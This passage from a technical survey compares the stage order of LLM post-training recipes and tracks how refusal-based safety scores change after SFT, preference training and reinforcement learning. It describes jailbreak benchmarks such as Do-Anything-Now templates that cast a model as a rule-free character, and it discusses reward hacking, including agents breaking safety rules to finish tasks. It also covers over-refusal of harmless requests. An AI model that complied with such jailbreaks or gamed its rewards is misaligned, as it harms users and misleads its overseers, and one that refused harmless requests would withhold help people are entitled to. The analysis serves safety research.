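Zhao and colleagues compare the SFT and DPO models only on multiple-choice tests. On four tests with worked examples in the prompt, DPO raised the average score from 70.4 to 71.7. Scores rose by 4.7 points on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and 3.8 on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), but fell by 2.2 on MMLU and 1.2 on WinoGrande (common sense). These scores are a poor measure of general ability because the base model had already trained on the training questions of several such benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU.

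Moxin's recipe adds more SFT between DPO and reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned the DPO model, which they also released as the chat model, on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems. The extra SFT made two passes over the data at ten times DPO's learning rate, so it may have overwritten much of what the model had learned from preferences. The reasoning model averaged 43.2 on four maths benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning works for small models, but they give no score for the model just before GRPO, so the improvement could have come mostly from the SFT on R1's reasoning.

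Trillion 7B, a Korean-centred multilingual model from Trillion Labs, follows Tülu 3's order more closely. According to the *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025), post-training had three stages:

1. SFT used about 800,000 examples, mostly English ones from Tülu 3, with some in Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The team merged three checkpoints trained with different random seeds.
2. DPO used about 200,000 pairs. The team combined Trillion's own answers with answers from Tülu 3's data, had Qwen 2.5 72B choose between them, and removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in length.
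3. GRPO used 10,000 prompts, mostly from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH.

Trillion 7B's post-training took about 360 GPU-hours and cost $896, out of $148,000 for the whole model. Tülu 3 8B's three stages used about 790 GPU-hours. The low cost helps explain why a team mainly interested in multilingual pretraining would adopt an existing recipe without testing other orders for the stages. Trillion 7B shows that the recipe is practical for a small team, but the report's account of post-training gives no scores for the separate stages, so readers can't tell what each one contributed.

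Two fully open releases from 2026 let outsiders make such measurements. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on AMD hardware through SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning on instruction following and, finally, on-policy distillation from several teachers. The developers released the checkpoints from the first three stages, along with the training code and data mixtures. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI initiative, also includes separate 8B checkpoints for SFT and DPO, as well as the preference data.

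*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses Ai2's Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and the final stage to study how models adapt to a user's variety of language.

### Preferences without reinforcement learning

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. Its developers wanted a public recipe for such a model and noted that most existing approaches relied on complex reinforcement learning and proprietary data. They used SFT and a preference stage, but no reinforcement learning.

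Before SFT, the model trained on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, including solutions by DeepSeek-R1. SFT then made four passes over 1.8 billion tokens, a little over half of them without reasoning. For the preference stage, Hugging Face used Tülu 3's pairs for direct answers. For reasoning, it made new pairs with Qwen3 32B as the strong model and Qwen3 0.6B as the weak one, the same models that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 four months later.

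The preference method was Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. Standard DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, whereas APO's anchored loss also controls whether an individual answer becomes more or less likely. Hugging Face reports that APO outperformed DPO in its internal tests and that the preference training stage improved maths, science, coding, chat and instruction following.

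After this stage, however, the model did worse on RULER, a test of how well models use long texts. Hugging Face traced the loss back to the earlier training on reasoning. The preference data may have contributed, because it contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. To repair the damage, the team averaged the weights of several APO checkpoints, then mixed in a small share of an earlier checkpoint that was good with long texts:

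$$\theta_{\text{final}} = 0.9\,\theta_{\text{APO}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{earlier}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights. The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and kept its performance on a wide range of other tasks.

This suggests that when a training stage damages earlier learning, developers can blend in some of the weights from before the damage instead of changing the order of the stages. Hugging Face did not test whether this would restore chat quality or refusals after reinforcement learning, but Olmo 3's public checkpoints would allow such a test.

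With reasoning on, SmolLM3 scored 36.7 on AIME 2025 and 30.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 9.3 and 15.2 with it off. A small model can evidently learn useful reasoning without its own reinforcement learning stage. SmolLM3 still benefited from reinforcement learning indirectly, because some of its training text was written by R1, which had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

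SmolLM3's model card calls it fully open, with public weights, data mixture and training settings. Hugging Face also promised to release intermediate checkpoints.

### Preferences last in Rufus-Air

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* recipe (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, ends with preference training. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. After SFT on 9 million public examples, the model goes through separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three more that train it as an agent to use general tools, write software and search the web. The eighth and last stage, which the team calls RLHF, is reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on preferences.

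Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily the model could exploit the reward. Maths and code came first because programs can check them reliably, and RLHF came last because a learned reward for open-ended answers is much easier to exploit. Instruction following was an exception. It came early even though an LM judge scored some of its requirements, because the model could already do most of what that stage required and they saw little room for it to exploit the reward.

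They included RLHF for two reasons. Final answers had grown longer over the earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them specifically for harmful or incoherent content. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to answers the model was writing at the time, which avoids stale preference pairs after a long run of reinforcement learning.

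Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, but used none of its preference labels. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the new answers, with a penalty for excessive length. They kept the checkpoint from iteration 29. If each iteration used one full batch, the model being trained had generated about 111,000 answers by then, similar to the number allowed for Tülu 3 8B's verifiable-reward stage.

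The next table shows scores before and after RLHF. Arena-Hard v2 compares answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. The last three rows are tests of web search and expert knowledge, in which the model uses search tools.

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench | 80.0 | 80.7 |
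| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| BrowseComp | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| Seal-0 | 54.0 | 51.4 |
| HLE-Verified | 51.1 | 51.1 |

Chat scores rose substantially, and there is no clear sign that reasoning suffered. The AIME 2024 score dropped by less than half a problem out of 30. The score on Seal-0, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, fell by 2.6 points. Chang and colleagues do not attribute this drop to any one stage, but RLHF was the only training between the two measurements. The drop may still be noise, since scores on the other two search tests barely changed.

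Keeping the losses small depended on the choice of prompts. When the team used HH-RLHF without filtering out defective examples, the model got noticeably worse at coding and instruction following. Prompts from HelpSteer3 made it worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following, apparently because the reward model could not score those answers reliably. A final preference stage can therefore damage earlier skills, and the published scores come from the version that Chang and colleagues chose after seeing this happen.

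RLHF did not fully fix Rufus-Air's weakness in creative writing either. The finished model scored 7.3 points below GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's own post-trained version of the same base model, which scored 60.3 on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard.

It is unknown whether the finished model refuses more or fewer harmful requests than it did after SFT. Chang and colleagues wanted the last stage to make answers harmless, but none of the benchmarks they list tests refusals. For the earlier instruction-following stage, they had also reduced the number of conversations in which the right response was to decline, to prevent over-refusal.

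### Which reward the model might exploit

Chang and colleagues argue that running RLHF last limits how long the model trains on a reward it can exploit. But that time depends on the length of the stage, so a run of 29 iterations gives the model the same number of chances to exploit the reward model wherever it comes in the sequence.

The position of RLHF matters more because of the stages that follow it. If RLHF had come straight after SFT, the six later stages could have weakened its effects on style or reinforced a bad habit that the reward model had encouraged. Chang and colleagues warn that their order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same weights. This is a better reason to put preference training last, although no later stage would then correct a bad habit learned there.

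Verma recommends the opposite order for an agent that deals with users and operates a web browser. The model should first learn valid actions through SFT, then politeness and safety rules through DPO, and only then how to complete tasks through reinforcement learning. Otherwise, Verma argues, the model may learn to give up politeness or break a safety rule to complete a few more tasks. The chapter offers this as practical advice and does not compare the two orders. Elsewhere in the book, Verma advises skipping preference training when a program can check the answer and only correctness matters.

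The preferences in Verma's recipe come from a guardrail, a checker that passes or fails each action. Suppose a task requires a form's priority field to be "High", and on the same page one attempt enters "High" while another enters "Low". The correct action becomes the chosen answer and the other the rejected one. Verma prefers this to comparing whole attempts, because a failed attempt may contain many good actions and a single bad one.

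Both arguments concern reward hacking, but of different rewards. Chang and colleagues worry that the model will learn to raise its score from a reward model without giving better answers. Verma worries that the model will complete more tasks by breaking rules that the task reward does not cover. Which danger is greater depends on how easily the model can exploit each reward and how much each reward leaves out.

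Teaching the rules first also does not guarantee that the model will still follow them after reinforcement learning. Under Verma's plan, the DPO model must pass more guardrail checks than the SFT model before reinforcement learning begins. To leave the reinforcement learning stage, the model must improve its task success without a collapse in the variety of its actions. Safety and success are not tested together until the following week, before launch. Repeating the guardrail test on checkpoints during reinforcement learning would reveal any loss sooner and also test Verma's argument for the order.

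### What a comparison across recipes can show

The table lists the order of stages in each recipe. "Preferences" covers both DPO-style training and reinforcement learning with a preference-trained reward model.

| Recipe | Order | Algorithms | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | SFT, preferences, RL | DPO, then PPO | Post-training data, code and stage checkpoints; open-weight base |
| Olmo 3 | SFT, preferences, RL | DPO, then GRPO | Data, code and checkpoints, including pretraining |
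| Trillion 7B | SFT, preferences, RL | DPO, then GRPO | Preview of the final model |
| Moxin 7B Reasoning | SFT, preferences, SFT, RL | DPO, then GRPO | Data, code, pretraining checkpoints and final models |
| Instella-MoE | SFT, preferences, RL, distillation | DPO, then RL on instructions | Data mixtures, code and stage checkpoints |
| SmolLM3 | SFT, preferences | APO | Weights, data mixture and training settings |
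| Rufus-Air | SFT, six RL stages, preferences | GSPO and GRPO | Detailed written recipe and public SFT data; open-weight base |

Rufus-Air used GSPO for reasoning and coding. GSPO is related to GRPO, but it limits how far the probability of a whole answer can shift, rather than that of each token.

Most of these recipes put preference training before reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence that the order is best. Trillion Labs and the Moxin team adopted Tülu 3's method, and Olmo 3 comes from the same institute as Tülu 3. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it through separate experiments.

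The preference method also varies with the position of the preference stage. Every recipe here that puts preference training before reinforcement learning uses DPO, while Rufus-Air, like DeepSeek-R1, used learned reward models near the end. Rufus-Air and R1 are also much larger than Trillion or Moxin and went through far more reinforcement learning, so a difference in results could come from the order, the preference method, the model's size or the amount of training. None of these teams reports running DPO after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and the study that swapped DPO and GRPO used survey opinions.

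Using the same base model removes only one of these differences. Rufus-Air, GLM-4.5-Air and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 all began as GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and they scored 88.3, 84.2 and 83.8 on AIME 2025. Rufus-Air's lead on this test came from SFT, since its SFT checkpoint had already scored 90.8 before the reinforcement learning stages.

Comparisons across recipes are better at showing what is possible than which order is best. Chang and colleagues showed that a large model can keep nearly all of its measured reasoning ability when preference training comes last, at least with carefully chosen prompts. They did not show that the model would have been worse with preference training first, and they say that their order worked but may not be the best one.

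Their strongest evidence about order concerns a different pair of stages, reasoning and instruction following. They trained on instruction following from the SFT checkpoint and from a checkpoint that had already been through reinforcement learning on reasoning. The gains were larger after reasoning training, especially on AdvancedIF, their most complex test of instructions. They suggest that the model has to reason about complicated constraints before it can satisfy them. Comparing a run that puts the preference stage before the capability stages with one that puts it after would give stronger evidence about its best position than all the recipes in the table.

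## Safety scores after each stage in the released models

Ai2 measured safety as well as capability after each stage of training. In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the safety score was highest after SFT and usually fell during both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. For most models, the larger drop came during preference optimisation. In Olmo 3's Think models, the score started low and rose during reinforcement learning, by 18 points in the 32B model.

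### What the Tülu 3 safety score measures

Lambert and colleagues average six benchmarks with equal weight. The model answers every prompt once, picking the most probable next token at each step. WildGuard, a model trained to moderate chatbot conversations, then classifies the answer as a refusal or as compliance. The benchmark score is the percentage of prompts for which the model correctly refused or complied.

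| Benchmark | Size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 | Harmful requests, from cybercrime to copyright violation |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | Plain prompts (55%) and adversarial ones (45%) |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Harmful questions and instructions, disguised with 13 methods of attack |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 | HarmBench requests placed inside jailbreak templates |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones in a similar style |
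| XSTest | 450 | 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Do-Anything-Now templates typically tell the model to play a character who has no rules. XSTest and WildJailbreak also test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill".

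The average rewards refusal so heavily that it cannot by itself distinguish good judgement from excessive caution. A model that refused every prompt would score 100 on four of the benchmarks and 44 on XSTest. On WildJailbreak it would score 90 if every prompt has equal weight, or 50 if the harmful and harmless groups have equal weight. Its average would be 89 or 82, about the same as the finished Tülu 3 models.

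WildGuard's classification also does not measure how dangerous an answer is. An answer that follows a jailbreak prompt counts as compliance even if it gives an attacker nothing useful.

Lambert and colleagues held back a test for every skill except safety during development. About 100,000 of the 111,000 safety-related prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data come from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, training sets from the same projects as two of the six safety tests. One of those projects also produced the WildGuard classifier.

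The team removed direct overlaps between the training and test prompts. A test prompt counted as a match if more than half its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a training prompt. Before the removal, WildGuardMix matched 39.7% of the Do-Anything-Now and 19.0% of the JailbreakTrigger prompts. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, matched 54.0% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts. This method catches copies and close variants, but not new prompts in the same style. The high scores after SFT may therefore overstate how well the models would resist unfamiliar attacks.

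### Tülu 3's losses by benchmark

The table gives scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 → 94.4 → 94.7 | 98.8 → 97.8 → 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 → 98.9 → 98.5 | 99.1 → 99.2 → 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 → 87.0 → 85.5 | 95.3 → 87.0 → 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 → 69.7 → 62.0 | 93.7 → 69.0 → 67.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.7 → 81.1 → 78.8 | 88.6 → 86.3 → 86.2 |
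| XSTest | 90.4 → 92.4 → 93.3 | 91.1 → 94.9 → 92.4 |
| Average | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |

At 405B, the average safety score fell from 87.7 to 85.5 after preference optimisation, then rose to 86.7 after reinforcement learning. The preference stage lowered safety at all three sizes, and accounted for more than three quarters of the total loss at 8B and almost nine tenths at 70B.

Most of the drop in safety scores came from disguised requests. The 8B model refused 265 of the 300 Do-Anything-Now prompts after SFT, 209 after DPO and 186 after RLVR. This benchmark accounts for more than half of the fall in the 8B average and about 70% of the fall in the 70B average. Refusals hardly changed on WildGuardTest, which has many plain requests and comes from the same project as some of the training data.

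The XSTest score rose instead. It combines refusals of unsafe requests with answers to safe ones, so the rise could come from either. But the 8B model also refused slightly less often on HarmBench after DPO, which makes a drop in over-refusal the more likely cause. The preference stage seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, so it handled harmless requests that look harmful better but disguised harmful requests worse.

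Lambert and colleagues also break down the 8B model's HarmBench refusals by type of harm. Refusals fell most for misinformation, from 100% to 85.2% to 79.6% across the three stages, which fits 54, 46 and 43 refusals out of 54 prompts. During RLVR, refusals rose slightly for cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities. RLVR left the 8B model's overall HarmBench refusal rate about the same, but further weakened its resistance to the same kinds of request inside a jailbreak template.

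The Do-Anything-Now score fell by a further net 23 prompts during RLVR. That would be about two standard deviations if the 300 prompts were independent, so the drop is probably real. But many of the prompts share a template, which makes this less certain. At 70B, the score fell by only four prompts. More than half of that model's small overall decline during RLVR came from XSTest, and its KL divergence stayed very low throughout the run.

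The finished models still have higher average safety scores than many of their contemporaries. Tülu 3 8B averages 85.5, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's post-trained version of the same base model, averages 75.2. At 70B, Tülu 3 averages 88.3 and Llama 76.5. On Do-Anything-Now, however, Tülu 3 70B refused 67.7% of prompts, compared with 80.0% for Llama. Tülu 3 70B had refused 93.7% after SFT alone, but fell behind Llama during the preference stage.

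### Why preference training may have weakened refusals

GPT-4o did not rate Tülu 3's candidate answers for harmlessness. Lambert and colleagues used 22 other models to generate candidate answers, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which refuse 45.0% and 61.7% of Do-Anything-Now prompts. The Tülu 3 8B SFT model refused 88.3%. For a disguised harmful request, the candidates may therefore often have included an answer that complied where the SFT model would have refused. If GPT-4o rated that answer as more helpful than a refusal, DPO would have taught the model to comply.

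This is only a hypothesis, because some models in the pool refused reliably. Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct refused 93.3% of the same prompts. Counting how often a refusal lost to a compliant answer in the public preference data would test the hypothesis directly.

Changing the judge would probably not have helped much by itself. Lambert and colleagues had five models rate the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then trained with DPO on each set of ratings. The resulting models' safety averages ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8. The criteria and the candidate answers seem more likely causes.

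When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety datasets from the 8B SFT mix, the safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores hardly changed. The finished 8B model still scores 10.8 points higher than the version trained without safety data, so the two later stages did not undo all of the safety training.

The 405B model's small recovery during RLVR may be due to its training prompts, which were all maths problems. About half of the smaller models' prompts were instructions with checkable constraints, and rewarding a model for following such instructions exactly could make it more compliant in general. But the 405B model is also far larger, and its RLVR run had only 75 steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts.

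### OLMo 2's safety scores

OLMo 2's safety scores by stage can be worked out from the averages given earlier. The average with safety covers ten benchmarks, and the average without it covers the other nine:

$$\text{safety} = 10 \times \text{average with safety} - 9 \times \text{average without safety}$$

For the 32B model after DPO, this gives 10 × 68.8 − 9 × 66.2 = 92.2. After RLVR, it gives 10 × 68.8 − 9 × 66.9 = 85.9. Because the averages are rounded to one decimal place, each result could be wrong by up to about one point.

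| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 93 | 90 | 88 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94 | 90 | 90 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 94 | 92 | 86 |

All four models scored lower at the end than after SFT, though the 7B model's loss is barely larger than the possible rounding error. Nearly all of the 13B model's loss came from the preference stage, as it had for Tülu 3. The 32B model, the clearest exception in either family, lost about two points in the preference stage and about six during RLVR.

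The amount of RLVR does not explain this difference, since the 13B model went through three rounds, the last two on maths alone, and its safety score barely fell. The algorithm may be a factor. Walsh and colleagues used PPO at 7B and 13B, where safety hardly changed during RLVR, and GRPO at 1B and 32B, where it fell. But there are only two models for each algorithm, and they differ in size and data, so this pattern is only a reason to run a proper comparison.

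The 32B model also gained more on unfamiliar constraints during RLVR than any other Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 model. This fits the idea that training on constraints makes a model more compliant. But Olmo 3 Think improved much more at following instructions, and its safety score rose.

### Comparing Olmo 3 with the earlier models

Some of the difference in safety scores between model generations could come from changes in the evaluation. Three models have scores from both the earlier evaluations and Olmo 3's, and all three scored lower in Olmo 3's. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 75.0 in Tülu 3's evaluation and 73.4 in Olmo 3's. The final OLMo 2 7B scored about 93 in the earlier evaluation and 91.1 in Olmo 3's, and the final OLMo 2 32B scored about 86 and 84.2.

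Each model scored roughly two points lower in the later evaluation. Random sampling may be part of the reason, because Olmo 3's standard settings sample each token at a temperature of 0.6, whereas Tülu 3's safety tests always used the most probable token. Such a small difference suggests that a 20-point gap between an OLMo 2 and an Olmo 3 model is real, but a gap of two or three points could come from the evaluation. Small changes are therefore best compared within one family.

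The machine learning laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt (AIML-TUDA) trained Ai2's finished Olmo 3 7B Think model for about one more pass through its reinforcement learning prompts. According to the model card for the resulting *Olmo-3.1-7B-Think*, this took 1,850 steps with the same data and settings, and no KL penalty. The table includes results for this model and for Ai2's own extended run at 32B.

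| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | – |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | – |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Like Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the Instruct models finish below their SFT safety scores, by 1.9 and 2.6 points. The drop occurred during reinforcement learning at 7B and during the preference stage at 32B. The increases of 0.4 and 0.6 points at the other stage are too small to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues' estimates of test noise do not cover safety.

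Goodfire found that Olmo 3's preference data made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, which fits the 32B Instruct result. The 7B Instruct model's safety average was about the same before and after DPO. This does not necessarily conflict with Goodfire's finding, because an average can stay level while refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones both change.

### Why the Think models started so low

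After SFT, the Think models scored about 25 points below the Instruct models. Ettinger and colleagues reused Tülu 3's safety prompts for Think but generated new reasoning and answers with DeepSeek-R1. Their tests of other models suggest that R1's outputs were poor training data for refusals. The 32B and 7B Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 63.6 and 54.0 on safety. Think 32B scored 64.8, very close to the 32B Qwen model.

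Safety examples also make up a smaller share of Think's SFT prompts, about 4% compared with 12% for Tülu 3. This may have contributed, although Think's data still included around 90,000 safety examples.

Reasoning before answering may lower the safety score. Qwen 3 32B can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. It scored 69.0 with reasoning and 81.6 without, while Qwen 3 8B scored 68.3 with and 78.4 without. The tests score only the final answer, so the difference is in what the models told the user. Long reasoning may lead a model to treat a disguised request as legitimate, but the scores are not enough to establish the cause.

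The Instruct models started from Think's SFT checkpoints, and one more round of SFT, on answers without reasoning, was enough to raise the safety average from about 65 to 89.5 at 7B and 92.1 at 32B. That round changed both the example answers and whether the model reasoned first, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

DPO made little difference to Think's safety. About 11,900 of its 200,000 preference prompts came from safety datasets. As with the other prompts, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the team did not require the chosen answer to be a refusal. If Qwen3 32B complied with a harmful request and Qwen3 0.6B refused, the pair trained Think to comply. Qwen3 32B scores 69.0 on safety, so its answers were unlikely to raise Think's score very far.

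### Why reinforcement learning raised the Think scores

Think 32B's safety score rose 3.5 points in the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning and another 14.8 by step 2,300. The 7B model gained 3.0 points in Ai2's run and 3.8 in the run by AIML-TUDA in Darmstadt. The AIML-TUDA result is some confirmation from outside Ai2 that longer training raises the score, but that run used the same recipe and data, so it does not show that other mixtures would have the same effect.

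None of the four categories in Think's reinforcement learning mix is labelled as safety, but the mix includes 7,129 chat prompts from Tülu 3's SFT data. About 12% of that data concerns safety or other requests a model should decline, so if Ettinger and colleagues sampled evenly from it, the mix contains about 840 such prompts. They also removed prompts centred on maths and code, which make up half of the Tülu 3 data, so the number could be closer to 1,700.

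Those prompts could have taught the model to refuse. For the Tülu 3 prompts, the team extracted reference answers from the SFT data, and Qwen3 32B judged each new answer against the reference. If the reference was a refusal, refusing would usually have scored better than complying. GRPO would then have made refusals more likely whenever a group of sampled answers included both. A model with a safety score of 65 would often produce such mixed groups, whereas one that almost always refused would produce few.

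The number of safety prompts left after filtering is uncertain. A small model answered each Tülu 3 prompt eight times, and the team discarded the prompt if the words in the answers overlapped too little or too much with those in the reference answer. When the reference is a short refusal, a long compliant answer shares few words with it, so the filter may have removed many of the prompts on which a model most needed to learn to refuse.

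The Instruct models' mix contains 18,955 of the Tülu 3 chat prompts, a larger share than in Think's mix, yet reinforcement learning lowered the 7B model's safety score and barely changed the 32B model's. This weakens this explanation somewhat, but both Instruct models already scored close to 90, so they had much less room to improve.

The sizes of the gains do not support better reasoning as the main cause of the higher safety scores, although it might also help a model to recognise a disguised request. For Think 32B, DPO raised the maths, reasoning and code benchmarks by an average of 2.4 points and safety by 0.5. The full reinforcement learning run raised the same benchmarks by an average of 2.9 points and safety by 18.3. In Darmstadt's extension, the reasoning average rose by only 0.9 points while safety rose by 3.8.

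Instruction following improved alongside safety, though not in proportion. Think 32B's average on IFEval and IFBench rose by 10.8 points in the first 750 steps and by 12.7 in the rest of the run, while safety rose about four times as much in the second period as in the first. Training on constraints may have helped improve safety, but these figures are little evidence that it was the main cause.

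The Think models could also have become more cautious without becoming better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The Tülu 3 suite rewards refusal so heavily that a model could score 83.6 on a similar suite and still refuse many harmless requests. The drop in AlpacaEval 2 scores, by 5.1 points in Ai2's extended run and 10.5 in Darmstadt's, gives some reason to suspect this. Widespread refusal of ordinary requests is very unlikely, since Think 32B satisfied 93.8% of the IFEval prompts at the end of its run, but the models might still refuse harmless requests that look harmful. Running XSTest on the checkpoints from before and after the extension, and scoring its safe and unsafe prompts separately, would show whether they do.

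The judged chat prompts have the most direct mechanism of these explanations. Researchers can test it with public materials by counting the safety prompts in the released mix and then repeating the 7B extension without them. If safety scores still rose, something else in the training would have to be the cause.

Whatever the cause, the rise limits what we can conclude about reinforcement learning from the earlier losses. The long run with mostly verifiable rewards erased Think 32B's AlpacaEval 2 gain from preference training but raised its safety score. This result may depend on Think's low starting score, since it had fewer learned refusals to lose than Tülu 3 or OLMo 2.

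## Experiments on whether verifiable rewards weaken refusals

A few studies compare a model's behaviour before and after training it on maths or code with a verifier. They find that this training changes how a model handles harmful requests much less than SFT on reasoning does, although models that had already learned to refuse became slightly less safe. Researchers also use "refusal" to mean answering "I don't know" to a question that has no answer, and the same kind of training nearly eliminates this behaviour.

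### Harmful requests before and after RLVR

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared eight fine-tuned models with the versions of Qwen2.5 they started from. Six were trained with RLVR, five on maths and one on code, and the other two with SFT on maths reasoning. Three of the RLVR models were already public, and the team trained the other three with Zeng and colleagues' recipe, stopping early.

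Every model answered 1,418 harmful requests from five collections. One classifier scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and a second, from the HarmBench project, labelled it harmful or not. RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average and hardly changed the score. SFT raised the share by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83.

The average for RLVR hides large differences between starting models. The table combines the five collections, weighted by their number of prompts.

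| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLVR, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
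| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average fell only because of the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math, a base model that gave harmful answers to most of the requests before RLVR. In the other four runs, the share of harmful answers rose by an average of 2.4 points. The clearest rise was in the 32B Instruct model, which went from 99 to 157 harmful answers out of 1,000 on BeaverTails, the largest collection. That increase is about four standard errors, and the other classifier's score rose there too.

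The three runs on Instruct models are the closest to Ai2's recipe, because those models had already learned to refuse. Their losses of 0.6 to 4.0 points are of the same order as Tülu 3's losses during RLVR. The claim "maintains safety guardrails" is therefore a little too strong for these models.

The contrast with SFT is large, but SFT also raised maths scores far more. RLVR moved the 32B model's score on a 500-problem sample of MATH from 81.6 to 82.2, and on AIME 2024 from 13.3 to 16.7, which is one more problem out of 30. The SFT models reached at least 91.6 and 53.3. A run that barely changes a model's maths scores could easily leave its refusals unchanged too. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison at equal accuracy suggests that reinforcement learning would still do less damage, but they did not test refusals.

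### What the theoretical bound assumes

Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on how far RLVR can change safety. In their account, a model first picks a path (a general way of responding) and then writes the tokens. For a given prompt, path $r$ leads to a correct answer with probability $g(r)$ and a safe one with probability $s(r)$. They assume that training changes how often the model takes each path but not these two probabilities.

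With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal model multiplies the probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The share of safe answers then changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where both terms are computed under the starting model. If safety and correctness are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. If they are not, the change can be no larger than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the average squared ratio of new to old path probabilities, minus 1.

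Refusing and passing the verifier can fail to be independent when a prompt is both harmful and checkable. Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful in exactly three paragraphs, and the verifier only counts paragraphs. The starting model refuses 80% of the time, and 10% of its refusals and 50% of its compliant answers have three paragraphs. Of all its answers, 8% are refusals that pass and 10% are compliant answers that pass, so ideal RLVR with a weak penalty lowers the refusal rate from 80% to 8/18, or 44%.

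The bound rules out little in such cases. When the penalty is weak enough for the ideal model to always be right, $\chi^2$ is $1/p - 1$, where $p$ is the starting model's pass rate. In the example, $p$ is 0.18 and the bound is 2.1, which rules out nothing because a share can't change by more than 1. Even at a pass rate of 90%, the bound allows a change of 33 percentage points.

Most harmful requests never appear in a maths run, so every path receives the same reward on them and the covariance is zero. In a real network, maths training can still change refusals through shared weights, which the path model leaves out. The theorem is consistent with the rise in the 32B Instruct model but does not help to predict it.

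### Recipes without the KL penalty

The derivation requires a KL penalty, which Olmo 3 and many other recent recipes drop, but the experiments depend on it much less. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for the 7B models they trained and 0.001 for the 32B model. At the lower value, the penalty for a shift of 10 nats is a thousandth of the reward for one correct answer. Their runs had almost no penalty, so early stopping probably did more to limit how much the models changed. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory about recipes without a KL penalty.

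The penalty often makes little difference to maths scores. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing it from GRPO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 53.4 to 54.0, but does not report safety results.

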